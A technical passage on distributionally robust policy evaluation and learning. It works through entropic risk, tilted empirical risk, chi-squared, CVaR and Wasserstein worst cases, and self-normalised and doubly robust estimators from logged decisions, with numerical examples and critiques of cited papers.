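This quantity is the entropic risk of the policy. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) calls the sample version the tilted empirical risk.

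### A penalty instead of a limit

Putting $f = tL$ in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\rho_t(\pi) = \sup_Q\left\{E_Q[L(\pi)] - \frac1t\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}.$$

With $t$ fixed, there is no longer an uncertainty set. The worst case is taken over every population at a finite divergence from $P$, after subtracting $1/t$ from its expected loss for each unit of divergence. The same formula gives a bound that holds for all populations at once, $E_Q[L] \le \rho_t + KL(Q\,\|\,P)/t$, which weakens as $Q$ moves away from $P$. For action B, which loses 1 with probability 0.4, the bound at $t = 0.6$ is $0.474 + 1.67\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)$.

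For a single policy whose loss varies, a penalty and a limit are interchangeable because each radius below $\log(1/\kappa)$ corresponds to one tilt. For policy B, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to $t = 0.904$.

The same tilt implies different radii for different policies. At $t = 1$, the divergence of the tilted distribution is 0.121 for B, 0.043 for an action that loses 1 with probability 0.05, and zero for action A, which always loses 0.5. When the tilt is small, the implied radius is about $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so fixing the tilt means evaluating high-variance policies against more distant populations.

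The robust policy at a given radius minimises the entropic risk at its own tilt, because the dual minimises over $\pi$ and $\alpha$ together, and once $\alpha$ is fixed at its best value, the term $\alpha\delta$ is the same for every policy. Li and colleagues make this point for EVaR. However, a policy that minimises the entropic risk at some tilt may not be robust at the corresponding radius. At $t = 0.6$ the entropic risk of B is 0.474, so B is better than A under the penalised objective. B's tilted distribution is then at a divergence of 0.045, and within that radius B's worst-case loss is 0.548, so A is better under the constrained objective. A becomes better under the penalised objective only at $t = 2\log 1.5 \approx 0.811$. No radius makes B the robust choice with a tilt between 0.405 and 0.811.

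The two objectives also weigh spread differently. For small $t$,

$$\rho_t(\pi) \approx \mu + \tfrac{t}{2}\sigma^2,$$

whereas the constrained worst case is about $\mu + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma$. (Li and colleagues describe the extra term as $t$ times the variance, which leaves out the factor of one half.) Converting losses from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies the mean by a thousand but the variance by a million. A fixed tilt can therefore rank policies differently in different currencies unless the analyst divides $t$ by the same factor. A fixed radius needs no such correction.

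### Risk aversion, distrust of the model, and machine learning

Howard and Matheson used the exponential average in 1972 to model sequential decisions by a risk-averse person. Suppose this person's dissatisfaction with a loss $L$ is $e^{tL}$. The certain loss $c$ that the person finds as bad as the random loss $L$ satisfies $e^{tc} = E_P[e^{tL}]$, so $c = \rho_t$. In this model, the person knows $P$ and dislikes large losses more than proportionally.

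Hansen and Sargent derived the same expression by starting from doubt about $P$. Their decision-maker suspects that the reference model is wrong and guards against alternatives, which are penalized in proportion to their KL divergence from it. Economists call these multiplier preferences, after the multiplier $1/t$. *On the Distributional Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models* (2022) applies entropic risk to people who choose with limited attention. Since both motivations lead to the same objective, we cannot tell from choices made under a single $P$ whether someone fears large losses or distrusts the model. An analyst who sets $t$ has to decide which of the two it represents, because the choice determines what information is needed. The people affected can tell the analyst how averse they are to large losses, but setting a penalty on divergence requires some idea of how far populations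 shift.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, brought the objective into general machine learning, with a model's parameters $\theta$ in place of a policy:

$$\hat\rho_t(\theta) = \frac1t\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{tL_i(\theta)}\right).$$

The gradient of the tilted objective is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. A standard training loop therefore needs little change. At each step, it computes the losses, converts them to weights and takes a weighted gradient step. Larger tilts make the objective less smooth and require smaller steps. Li and colleagues report that tilted training took two to three times as long as ordinary training in their case studies.

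With logged decisions, the average inside the logarithm also needs propensity weights.

### From the smallest loss to the largest

The entropic risk $\rho_t$ rises with $t$. It tends to the mean loss as $t \to 0$ and to the largest loss, $L_{\max}$, as $t \to \infty$, because the largest loss comes to dominate the exponential average. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of models that includes linear regression with squared loss, increasing a positive tilt never raises the fitted model's largest loss and never lowers its average loss. The tilt thus controls the trade-off between average and worst-case performance, and they choose it using validation data, trying values from 0.1 to 200.

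A negative tilt turns the objective round. The weights $e^{tL}$ now shrink as the loss grows, and the formula becomes a best case:

$$\rho_t(\pi) = \inf_Q\left\{E_Q[L(\pi)] + \frac{1}{|t|}\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}, \qquad t < 0.$$

As $t \to -\infty$, it tends to the smallest loss. Favoring small losses makes sense when the largest ones come from corrupted records. Li and colleagues tested this approach on predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds, after replacing a share of the training targets with random numbers. The table gives the root mean square error on clean test data.

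| Method | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression, a specialised method | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted, $t = -2$ | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Least squares on the clean records only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The corruption here was random and unrelated to the features. A method can ignore such noise because only the clean records are consistent with one another. The experiment doesn't test systematic errors, such as one hospital miscoding its deaths.

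The sign of the tilt matters a great deal in policy learning because a positive tilt increases the weight of a patient with a very high loss, while a negative tilt nearly removes it. The high loss may come from a typing error, or the patient may belong to a small group that will be larger at deployment, and the analyst cannot tell which from the loss alone. When the groups are known, Li and colleagues compute a tilted loss within each group and then tilt again across groups, so that a negative tilt within groups discounts bad records while a positive tilt across groups gives more weight to the worst-off group. A large enough negative tilt can also make the objective nonconvex, with several local minima, even when each individual loss is convex.

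With binary losses, a fixed tilt of either sign again selects the same policy as the ordinary average.

### Divergences other than KL

Exponential weights come from the logarithm in the KL divergence, and other divergences give other weights. The Cressie–Read family indexes many of them by a number $k$. With $w = dQ/dP$,

$$D_k(Q\,\|\,P) = E_P\left[\frac{w^k - kw + k - 1}{k(k-1)}\right].$$

KL is the limit $k \to 1$. At $k = 2$ the divergence is $\tfrac12E_P[(w-1)^2]$, half the usual chi-squared divergence. Since $w$ averages to 1, the constraint $D_k \le \delta$ for $k > 1$ is just a limit on a moment of the weights, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out:

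$$E_P[w^k] \le 1 + k(k-1)\delta.$$

Write $b_k$ for the $k$-th root of the right-hand side, and let $k_* = k/(k-1)$. For any threshold $c$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$E_Q[L] \le c + E_P\big[w\,(L-c)_+\big] \le c + b_k\,\Big(E_P\big[(L-c)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*},$$

where $(L-c)_+$ is the excess of the loss over $c$, or zero if there is none. As with KL, any value of the unknown gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest bound equals the worst-case loss:

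$$\sup_{D_k(Q\|P)\le\delta}E_Q[L] = \inf_c\left\{c + b_k\,\Big(E_P\big[(L-c)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}\right\}.$$

Duchi and Namkoong derive this form in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), and *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) states the version for rewards. Mo and colleagues use it to learn treatment rules. There is again only one unknown, now a threshold $c$ on the loss. Hölder's inequality holds with equality when $w$ is proportional to $(L-c)_+^{1/(k-1)}$, so the worst-case population gives no weight to people with losses below $c$.

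**Chi-squared.** At $k = 2$ the dual is

$$\inf_c\left\{c + \sqrt{1+2\delta}\,\sqrt{E_P\big[(L-c)_+^2\big]}\right\},$$

and the weights rise in a straight line above $c$. If $c$ lies below every loss, nobody drops out and the worst case is exactly $\mu + \sqrt{2\delta\,\sigma^2}$, the formula that approximates the KL worst case at small radii. At larger radii the formula would require negative weights, which the threshold prevents, so the chi-squared worst case never exceeds the largest possible loss.

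**CVaR.** Letting $k$ grow while holding $b_k$ fixed at $1/\zeta$ turns the moment limit into a cap, $dQ/dP \le 1/\zeta$. The dual becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\zeta(L) = \inf_c\left\{c + \frac1\zeta\,E_P\big[(L-c)_+\big]\right\},$$

the average loss of the worst-off share $\zeta$. Everyone above the threshold gets the same weight, $1/\zeta$, and everyone below it gets none. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) writes the same quantity as an average of the upper quantiles of the loss.

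CVaR can be interpreted without any notion of divergence, as a bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least $\zeta$ of the training population. Such a group has a density of at most $1/\zeta$ relative to the whole, so its average loss is at most the CVaR, whether or not anyone has identified the group. *DORO* (2021) uses this bound and adds that the chi-squared worst case is at least the CVaR when the radius is suitably chosen. A radius of $(1/\zeta - 1)/2$ is enough, because weights capped at $1/\zeta$ have a mean square of at most $1/\zeta$. For groups of at least 20%, this radius is 2.

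The table compares the weights for losses of 0, 1 and 10 with probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. The average loss is 0.68. Each method is set so that its worst-case average is exactly 2, which requires a KL radius of 0.195, a chi-squared radius of 0.432 and a CVaR share of 0.18.

| Loss | Training probability | Weight under KL | Weight under chi-squared | Weight under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
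| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 7.68 | 7.10 | 5.56 |

KL puts the most weight on the rare large loss and slightly reduces the weight of the moderate one. CVaR nearly doubles the weight of the moderate loss. (Its threshold is a loss of exactly 1, so the weight of 1.85 is an average over people at the threshold.) A KL policy would therefore allow a larger number of moderate losses to avoid a few catastrophes.

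### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed losses can make the KL worst case infinite, but Duchi and Namkoong point out that for members of the family with $k > 1$, a finite moment of order $k_*$ is enough to keep the worst case finite. Chi-squared requires the second moment and CVaR only the first, and the required order increases as $k$ approaches 1.

Suppose losses exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x \ge 1$, so that their mean is 1.5. The worst-case loss is 1.89 for chi-squared at a radius of 0.1, and the CVaR of the worst-off 10% is 3.23. The KL worst case is infinite, and so is the entropic risk at every positive tilt. A fixed tilt can give an infinite risk even when the KL worst case is finite. This happens if the tail falls like $e^{-\lambda x}$ and the tilt is fixed above $\lambda$. The KL worst case stays finite because its dual minimizes over all positive tilts, including those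 below $\lambda$.

The problem doesn't show in a sample, because an average over $n$ records is always finite. The tilted empirical risk is at least the largest observed loss minus $(\log n)/t$. In the example with $t = 1$, the largest of 10,000 losses is typically around 22, so the estimate is at least about 12. With a million records, the largest loss is typically around 100 and the estimate is at least about 86. The estimate grows with more data and does not converge.

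Chi-squared worst cases are finite more often but can still be extreme. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) studies the worst-case CVaR over a chi-squared ball as the worst-off share shrinks. For heavy-tailed losses, it grows roughly as the square of the CVaR under $P$, because the constraint lets the probability of a rare tail event rise from $p$ to about $\sqrt{2\delta p}$. At $\delta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-million event could have a probability of about one in 2,200.

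### Wasserstein distance

All the divergences so far compare probabilities point by point. They assign no meaning to the difference between a patient of 59 and one of 60, and for $k \ge 1$ they forbid any outcome that had probability zero in training. The Wasserstein distance measures instead how far probability has to move. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use the version

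$$W(P,Q) = \inf\,E\big[(Z-Z')^2\big],$$

where $Z$ has distribution $P$, $Z'$ has distribution $Q$, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing the two. If every patient in $Q$ is one year older than a counterpart in $P$, the distance is 1, even if some of the new ages never occurred in training.

The dual again has a single price $\alpha$:

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\delta}E_Q[L(Z)] = \inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha\delta + E_P\Big[\sup_z\big\{L(z) - \alpha(Z-z)^2\big\}\Big]\right\}.$$

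Each record moves to the point $z$ that maximises the loss minus the penalty for moving. If the loss is linear in $z$ with slope $g$, the record moves by $g/(2\alpha)$, and the worst case is $\mu + |g|\sqrt\delta$, which does not depend on the variance. Wasserstein therefore penalises policies whose losses change steeply when a person's data change, whereas KL penalises those whose losses vary across people.

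When the quantity being moved is the loss itself, that slope is 1 for every policy. If the losses are unbounded, the worst case adds $\sqrt\delta$ to both A and B, so B has the lower worst-case loss at every radius. A KL ball doesn't change A's worst-case loss, so it gives no protection to an analyst who worries that a supposedly certain loss of 0.5 might turn out to be 0.6.

The gain in realism requires a metric, so someone has to decide how many years of age equal ten points of blood pressure, or how far apart two diagnoses are. Recording age in months rather than years changes the answer, whereas KL is the same under any one-to-one recoding. Computing the inner supremum also requires knowing the loss at points where the log may have no data. This can be harmless for outcomes, as when the loss is a known function of blood pressure, but for covariates it requires knowing how a treatment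 affects people unlike any in the log.

Shen and colleagues avoid this last difficulty by assuming that covariates and outcomes come from known, finite lists, that every covariate value has a probability bounded away from zero, and that the function that turns outcomes into losses is known. They use separate balls for the covariates and for the outcomes of each covariate–action pair. Their bound on the error in the estimated worst-case loss shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, with a factor that grows with the lengths of the two lists, and does not depend on the radius. They contrast it with a 2022 KL bound by Mu and colleagues that grows without limit as the radius shrinks. That growth must be an artefact of the proof, because the KL worst case at radius zero is an ordinary mean.

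Computation is harder than with KL because each record needs its own inner maximisation over the whole list of possible values. The paper replaces each maximum with a smooth exponential average and then samples candidate points at random, so the number of loss evaluations no longer depends on the length of the list. For a list of $m$ values, the smoothing adds an error of at most $\log m$ divided by the smoothing parameter.

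The experiment uses data from the International Stroke Trial, which had 19,435 patients. Shen and colleagues compared giving aspirin and heparin with giving neither. The loss counts adverse events within 14 days and counts a death as three. To create a shift, they removed from the training set half of the patients who were not fully conscious. The average loss of a random policy was 0.28 in the training set and 0.38 in the test set. The table shows the estimated worst-case loss of that policy.

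| Method | Radius | Estimated worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL, separate balls | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| KL, separate balls | 0.1 | 0.374 |
| KL, separate balls | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.1 | 1.05 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that KL fails to give a valid upper bound at its two smaller radii. This is weaker evidence against KL than it looks. If a share $q$ of the original patients is not fully conscious and half of them are removed, the KL divergence between the original and test populations is $q\log2 + \log(1-q/2)$, which is at most 0.06 for any $q$. A radius of 0.1 therefore contains the shift, and the shortfall of 0.006 must come from sampling or modelling error. All the Wasserstein values are valid upper bounds, but even the lowest is 55% above the actual loss. For learned policies, the main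 comparison lists each method's own worst-case value, which does not show which policy would do better on the test patients.

A synthetic example in the same paper gives a clearer reason to use a distance that accounts for geometry. With 51 possible values between 0 and 10 and a loss equal to the square of the value, the true test loss was 35.58. At radii equal to the true distances, the KL worst case was 49.84 and the Wasserstein worst case was 43.36. Moving only the largest training value from 10 to 12 raised them to 53.07 and 43.72. The Wasserstein estimate is better if the 12 is a recording error, but the larger KL increase is appropriate if some patients really are that ill.

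*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) connects Wasserstein robustness with declining to decide. It lets the potential outcomes shift within a Wasserstein ball defined by the distance moved, not its square. In terms of losses, a shift of up to $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the worst-case expected loss of a person who gets a definite action. It adds only $\delta/2$ for a person whose treatment depends on a coin toss, because an adversary who puts the whole shift on one potential outcome affects the action taken only half the time. Tossing the coin is therefore better wherever the two actions differ in expected loss by less than $\delta$. Sawarni and colleagues show that this objective equals one in which the policy may abstain and earns a bonus of $\delta/2$ over a random choice when it does. Policies that always commit to an action all receive the same penalty,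 so the best of them is the same as without the shift. The formula requires the limit on shifts to apply separately at each covariate value, since an adversary with one pooled limit would use it all on people with a definite action.

The table sets the objectives side by side. The chi-squared and CVaR rows are special cases of the Cressie–Read dual.

| Distance | Dual form | Worst-case weights | Distributions excluded |
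|---|---|---|---|
| KL, limit $\delta$ | $\inf_\alpha\{\alpha\log E_P[e^{L/\alpha}] + \alpha\delta\}$ | Proportional to $e^{L/\alpha}$ | Divergence above $\delta$; anything with outcomes unseen under $P$ |
| KL, penalty $1/t$ | $\frac1t\log E_P[e^{tL}]$ | Proportional to $e^{tL}$ | Only those at infinite divergence, including any with unseen outcomes |
| Cressie–Read, $k > 1$ | $\inf_c\{c + b_k(E_P[(L-c)_+^{k_*}])^{1/k_*}\}$ | Proportional to $(L-c)_+^{1/(k-1)}$ | $E_P[w^k]$ above $b_k^k$; unseen outcomes |
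| Chi-squared, $k = 2$ | $\inf_c\{c + \sqrt{1+2\delta}\,(E_P[(L-c)_+^2])^{1/2}\}$ | Linear above $c$, zero below | Mean squared weight above $1+2\delta$; unseen outcomes |
| CVaR, share $\zeta$ | $\inf_c\{c + \frac1\zeta E_P[(L-c)_+]\}$ | $1/\zeta$ above $c$, zero below | Any weight above $1/\zeta$; unseen outcomes |
| Wasserstein, squared cost | $\inf_\alpha\{\alpha\delta + E_P[\sup_z(L(z)-\alpha(Z-z)^2)]\}$ | Moves records instead of reweighting them | Average squared movement above $\delta$ |

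## Estimating worst-case loss from logged decisions

The only unknown average in the dual is $E_P[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}]$, which inverse-propensity weighting can estimate from the logged decisions. The estimate depends heavily on whether the estimator applies the weights before or after taking the exponential.

### The self-normalised estimator

Blanchet and colleagues take the exponential first. Each record gets the usual inverse-propensity weight,

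$$w_i = \frac{1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{e(A_i\mid X_i)},$$

and the estimate of the exponential average is

$$\hat W(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and inserting it into the dual gives

$$\hat R_\delta(\pi) = \inf_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{\alpha\log\hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\delta\big\}.$$

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The estimate is therefore the exact worst-case loss of an artificial population that contains the agreeing records in their reweighted proportions. In the four-record training log of the first section, the self-normalised estimate of unemployment under the 12-year rule is 0.385, and the worst-case estimate at $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.606.

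Si and colleagues had earlier divided by the number of records $n$ instead. They found that this version evaluated a single policy about as well but became very unstable when used to search for one. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain the trouble. Let $S$ be the average weight, $\frac1n\sum_i w_i$. Without normalisation the exponential average is $S\,\hat W(\alpha)$, so the dual objective becomes

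$$\alpha\log\hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\,(\delta + \log S).$$

Omitting the normalisation thus changes the radius from $\delta$ to $\delta + \log S$. In the four-record log, the 12-year rule has $S = (1.25 + 2)/4 = 0.8125$, which changes the radius from 0.1 to $-0.108$. The objective then falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the estimated worst-case loss is minus infinity. For the policy that trains nobody, $S = 1.75$ and the radius becomes 0.660, which raises the estimate from its normalised value of 0.898 to 1.

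Kallus and colleagues prove that the unnormalised estimate is infinite exactly when the average weight $S$ is less than $e^{-\delta}$. Suppose the old decision-maker chose each of 100 people's actions by tossing a fair coin. At $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is minus infinity whenever 45 or fewer of them got the action that $\pi$ recommends, which happens in about 18% of samples. With 1,000 people, the estimate is minus infinity in about 0.1% of samples. This probability goes to zero as the sample grows, but small radii and moderate samples are common in practice. In ordinary policy evaluation, by contrast, a wrong average weight only multiplies the estimate by a constant.

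### The limit theorem

Write $r$ for the weight that the worst-case distribution puts on a person, $r = e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}/E_P[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}]$, with $\alpha$ at its minimising value. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, if this $\alpha$ is positive,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat R_\delta(\pi) - R_\delta(\pi)\big) \to N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 = \alpha^2\,E_P\left[\frac{(r-1)^2}{e(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right].$$

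The theorem assumes known propensities, unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded losses. It also requires the conditional probability, or density, of every possible loss to be bounded away from zero. If the minimising $\alpha$ is zero, the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

The variance contains no term for uncertainty about $\alpha$, although the analyst estimates $\alpha$ from the same records. This is because the dual objective is flat at its minimum, so an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in $\alpha$ changes the objective only by order $1/n$. Si and colleagues make this precise by showing that the whole curve $\hat W(\alpha)$ converges over a range of $\alpha$, then computing how its minimum responds to a small change in the curve.

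Low propensities raise the variance, as in any weighted estimate, and so does uneven weighting of people in the worst case. At small radii, $r - 1 \approx (L-\mu)/\alpha$, so $\sigma^2$ is close to $E_P[(L-\mu)^2/e(\pi(X)\mid X)]$, the variance of the ordinary self-normalised average. At larger radii, the variance depends on how common the bad outcome is. The table compares action B, which loses 1 with probability 0.4, with an action that loses 1 with probability 0.01. The log has 1,000 records, and the logged action matches the policy's in half of them.

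| Radius δ | Worst-case loss of B | Standard error | Worst-case loss, rare outcome | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.022 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.018 | 0.222 | 0.029 |

For B, the robust estimate is no less precise than the ordinary one. For the rare outcome, the robust estimate's standard error at $\delta = 0.5$ is more than six times the ordinary one, because the estimate depends heavily on about five records.

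The normal approximation also assumes that the log contains some bad outcomes. If only 100 records agree with the policy, a bad outcome with probability 0.01 is missing from those records in about 37% of logs. The estimated worst-case loss is then zero at every radius, because reweighting cannot add an outcome that no record contains.

Normalisation improves precision as well as stability. Under the limit theorem that Si and colleagues proved for the unnormalised version, B's standard error at $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.042, almost twice the value in the table.

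### Why the order of operations matters

*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019), by Faury and colleagues, uses a similar formula in which the propensity weight is inside the exponential:

$$\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{\alpha\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{w_iL_i/\alpha}\right) + \alpha\delta\right\}.$$

Blanchet and colleagues remark, without proof, that this formula does not converge to the worst-case loss. The two-action example proves it. Action A always loses 0.5, so its worst-case loss is 0.5 at every radius. If the old decision-maker chose A half the time, the weighted loss $w_iL_i$ is 1 for half the records and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore converges to the worst-case loss for a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is 0.720 at $\delta = 0.1$.

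The limit also changes with the habits of the old decision-maker, which have no bearing on how either action will perform at deployment:

| Share of the log with action A | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.596 | 1.126 |
| 50% | 0.720 | 0.790 |
| 20% | 0.988 | 0.671 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.500 | 0.622 |

In the first row, the limit for B is above 1, although B cannot lose more than 1. In the third row, the ranking is wrong, and more data would only make an analyst more confident in the wrong choice.

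Si and colleagues observe that the formula amounts to perturbing the data-collecting policy as well as the population. In the 50% row, the worst case for A keeps every loss at 0.5 and raises the share of records with action A from 50% to 72%. This raises the average because a record with another action counts as a weighted loss of zero. When the exponential is applied before the weighting, records with other actions drop out of the sum, so the average cannot be raised this way.

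### Guarding against sampling error

The formula of Faury and colleagues is better suited to a different problem, counterfactual risk minimisation, where the deployment population is the same as the training population and the danger is that a policy has a low estimated loss by luck. The risk is greatest for policies that rarely agree with the log, because their estimates depend on a few large weights. Tilting the weighted loss penalises these policies. Faury and colleagues present this as a generalisation of sample-variance penalisation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to each policy's estimated loss.

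When the radius $\delta$ is small, the formula is close to the average weighted loss plus $\sqrt{2\delta v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the weighted loss. The standard error of that average is $\sqrt{v/n}$, so a radius of $\delta = c^2/(2n)$ adds $c$ standard errors. With $c = 1.645$, the usual multiplier for a one-sided 95% confidence bound, the radius is about $1.35/n$. For action A in a log of 1,000 records with equal shares, this radius gives an estimate of 0.526.

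The radius should shrink as the log grows if it was chosen to account for sampling error, but not if it was chosen to account for a change of population. A hospital can estimate its past population very precisely from a million old records, but those records don't make next year's patients any more similar to that population.

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give a recent version with a fixed tilt and no radius. They work with nonnegative rewards and a negative parameter. Setting loss equal to minus reward makes the losses zero or negative and the tilt $t$ positive:

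$$\hat V_t(\pi) = \frac1t\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,w_iL_i}\right), \qquad L_i \le 0.$$

This estimator is sensitive to the sign of the losses. A record with a propensity of 0.01 and a loss of $-1$ has a weighted loss of $-100$. At $t = 0.1$ it contributes $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, to the sum, so one lucky record cannot make a policy's estimated loss extremely low. If the same record had a loss of $+1$, it would contribute $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and would dominate the estimate. Adding a constant to every loss, which is harmless in the self-normalised estimator, can therefore completely change the estimate here.

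Their main result allows the weighted loss to have infinite variance. For some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, it requires only that

$$E\big[|wL|^{1+\varepsilon}\big] \le \nu.$$

The estimator then overstates the expected loss by at most $t^\varepsilon\nu/(1+\varepsilon)$ on average. With a tilt of $n^{-1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, this bound shrinks like $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, and so does the regret of a policy chosen from a finite class. When ordinary inverse-propensity weighting has finite variance, this estimator's variance is no larger. Because the tilt goes to zero as $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the average loss in the training population and gives no protection against a shift at deployment.

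The gain can be large when tails are heavy. In one simulation, Behnamnia and colleagues drew 1,000 actions from a normal distribution, with a reward that grows exponentially in the square of the action. In the heavier-tailed of two settings, they obtained the following results over 10,000 runs. (Their text and table disagree about the parameter that sets the tail, so the exact setting is uncertain.)

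| Estimator | Size of bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.029 | 133.5 | 133.5 |
| Truncated weights | 0.053 | 133.7 | 133.7 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.564 | 0.458 | 0.776 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.615 | 0.292 | 0.670 |

Nearly all the improvement over the first two rows comes from accepting some bias to get a much smaller variance. Logarithmic smoothing, which compresses each weighted reward separately, does almost as well.

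A simpler test estimates the mean of a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. With ten draws, a fixed tilt of 0.1 reduces the mean squared error from 1.54 to 0.13. The results for larger samples are not reliable. At 10,000 draws, the reported variance of the tilted estimator is 0.027, but it should be at most about 0.003 because the estimator is a smooth function of an average of 10,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1.

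This estimator offers much less benefit when rewards are 0 or 1. On an image-classification task converted into logged decisions, policies learned with it classified 88.5% of images correctly, compared with 89.2% for the best alternative. When the experimenters severely corrupted the propensities and used a less accurate logging policy, its policies classified 82.2% correctly, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative.

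### A regression for every α

When an analyst has to estimate the propensities with a flexible method, the fits usually converge more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, and their error passes directly into the self-normalised estimate.

For the ordinary average loss, the standard remedy is the doubly robust estimator. It predicts each person's loss under $\pi$ with a regression $\hat\mu$, and then uses the agreeing records to correct the prediction:

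$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\hat\mu(X_i,\pi(X_i)) + w_i\big(L_i - \hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

In the robust problem, $e^{L/\alpha}$ takes the place of $L$, so the regression has to estimate

$$f_0(x,a;\alpha) = E\big[e^{L/\alpha}\mid X=x, A=a\big].$$

This function depends on $\alpha$, which the analyst does not yet know, so searching for the best $\alpha$ seems to require a new regression at every value tried. A single regression for the average loss cannot replace them, because the average of an exponential is not the exponential of the average. If the loss $L$ is always 0 or 1, one regression for the probability that $L = 1$ is enough for all $\alpha$, because $e^{L/\alpha} = 1 + (e^{1/\alpha}-1)L$. This shortcut does not work for losses that take many values, such as hospital costs or blood pressure.

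### Localisation

Kallus and colleagues avoid the search by turning the dual into a set of equations. Define

$$W_0(\alpha) = E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}\big], \qquad W_1(\alpha) = E_P\big[L(\pi)\,e^{L(\pi)/\alpha}\big].$$

Setting the derivative of the dual objective to zero gives an equation for the minimising $\alpha$, and substituting the solution gives the worst-case loss:

$$\log W_0(\alpha) + \delta = \frac{W_1(\alpha)}{\alpha\,W_0(\alpha)}, \qquad R_\delta(\pi) = \alpha\log W_0(\alpha) + \alpha\delta.$$

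For action B at $\delta = 0.1$, we have $\alpha \approx 1.106$, $W_0 \approx 1.588$ and $W_1 \approx 0.988$. Both sides of the first equation are then about 0.562, and the second equation gives 0.622, as before.

The analyst next obtains a rough value $\alpha_0$, for example from the self-normalised estimator, and fits just two outcome regressions at that value:

$$f_j(x,a) = E\big[L^j e^{L/\alpha_0}\mid X=x, A=a\big], \qquad j = 0, 1.$$

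The doubly robust estimates of $W_0$ and $W_1$ use these fixed regressions, but leave $\alpha$ free in the part that comes directly from the log:

$$\hat W_j(\alpha) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\hat f_j(X_i,\pi(X_i)) + w_i\big(L_i^j e^{L_i/\alpha} - \hat f_j(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $w_i$ uses the estimated propensity $\hat e$. Solving the first equation with $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_1$ in place of the true averages gives the final $\hat\alpha$. The second equation then gives the worst-case loss.

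It may seem odd to use regressions fitted at the wrong $\alpha$. To see why this works, treat $\hat f_j$ and $\hat e$ as fixed functions and compute the bias of $\hat W_j(\alpha)$:

$$E_P\left[\Big(\hat f_j - f_j\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\Big)\right],$$

where all the functions are evaluated at $(X,\pi(X))$ and $f_j$ now stands for the correct regression at $\alpha$. The bias is an average of products. If the propensities are exact it is zero, however poor the regression, and if the regression is exact it is zero, however poor the propensities.

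Suppose that an analyst evaluating B starts from $\alpha_0 = 1$ instead of 1.106. The regression for $W_0$ then converges to 1.687 when the right answer is 1.588, an error of 0.099. If the estimated propensity is also wrong, at 0.55 when the truth is 0.5, the bias in $\hat W_0$ is $0.099 \times 0.091 \approx 0.009$. With the regression omitted altogether, it would be $-0.144$. (Self-normalisation would remove this particular error because it is the same for everyone, but not one that varies with the covariates.)

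This insensitivity is called Neyman orthogonality. It means the estimating equations have zero derivative with respect to the nuisance functions at their true values, so small errors in those functions have only a second-order effect.

### Cross-fitting

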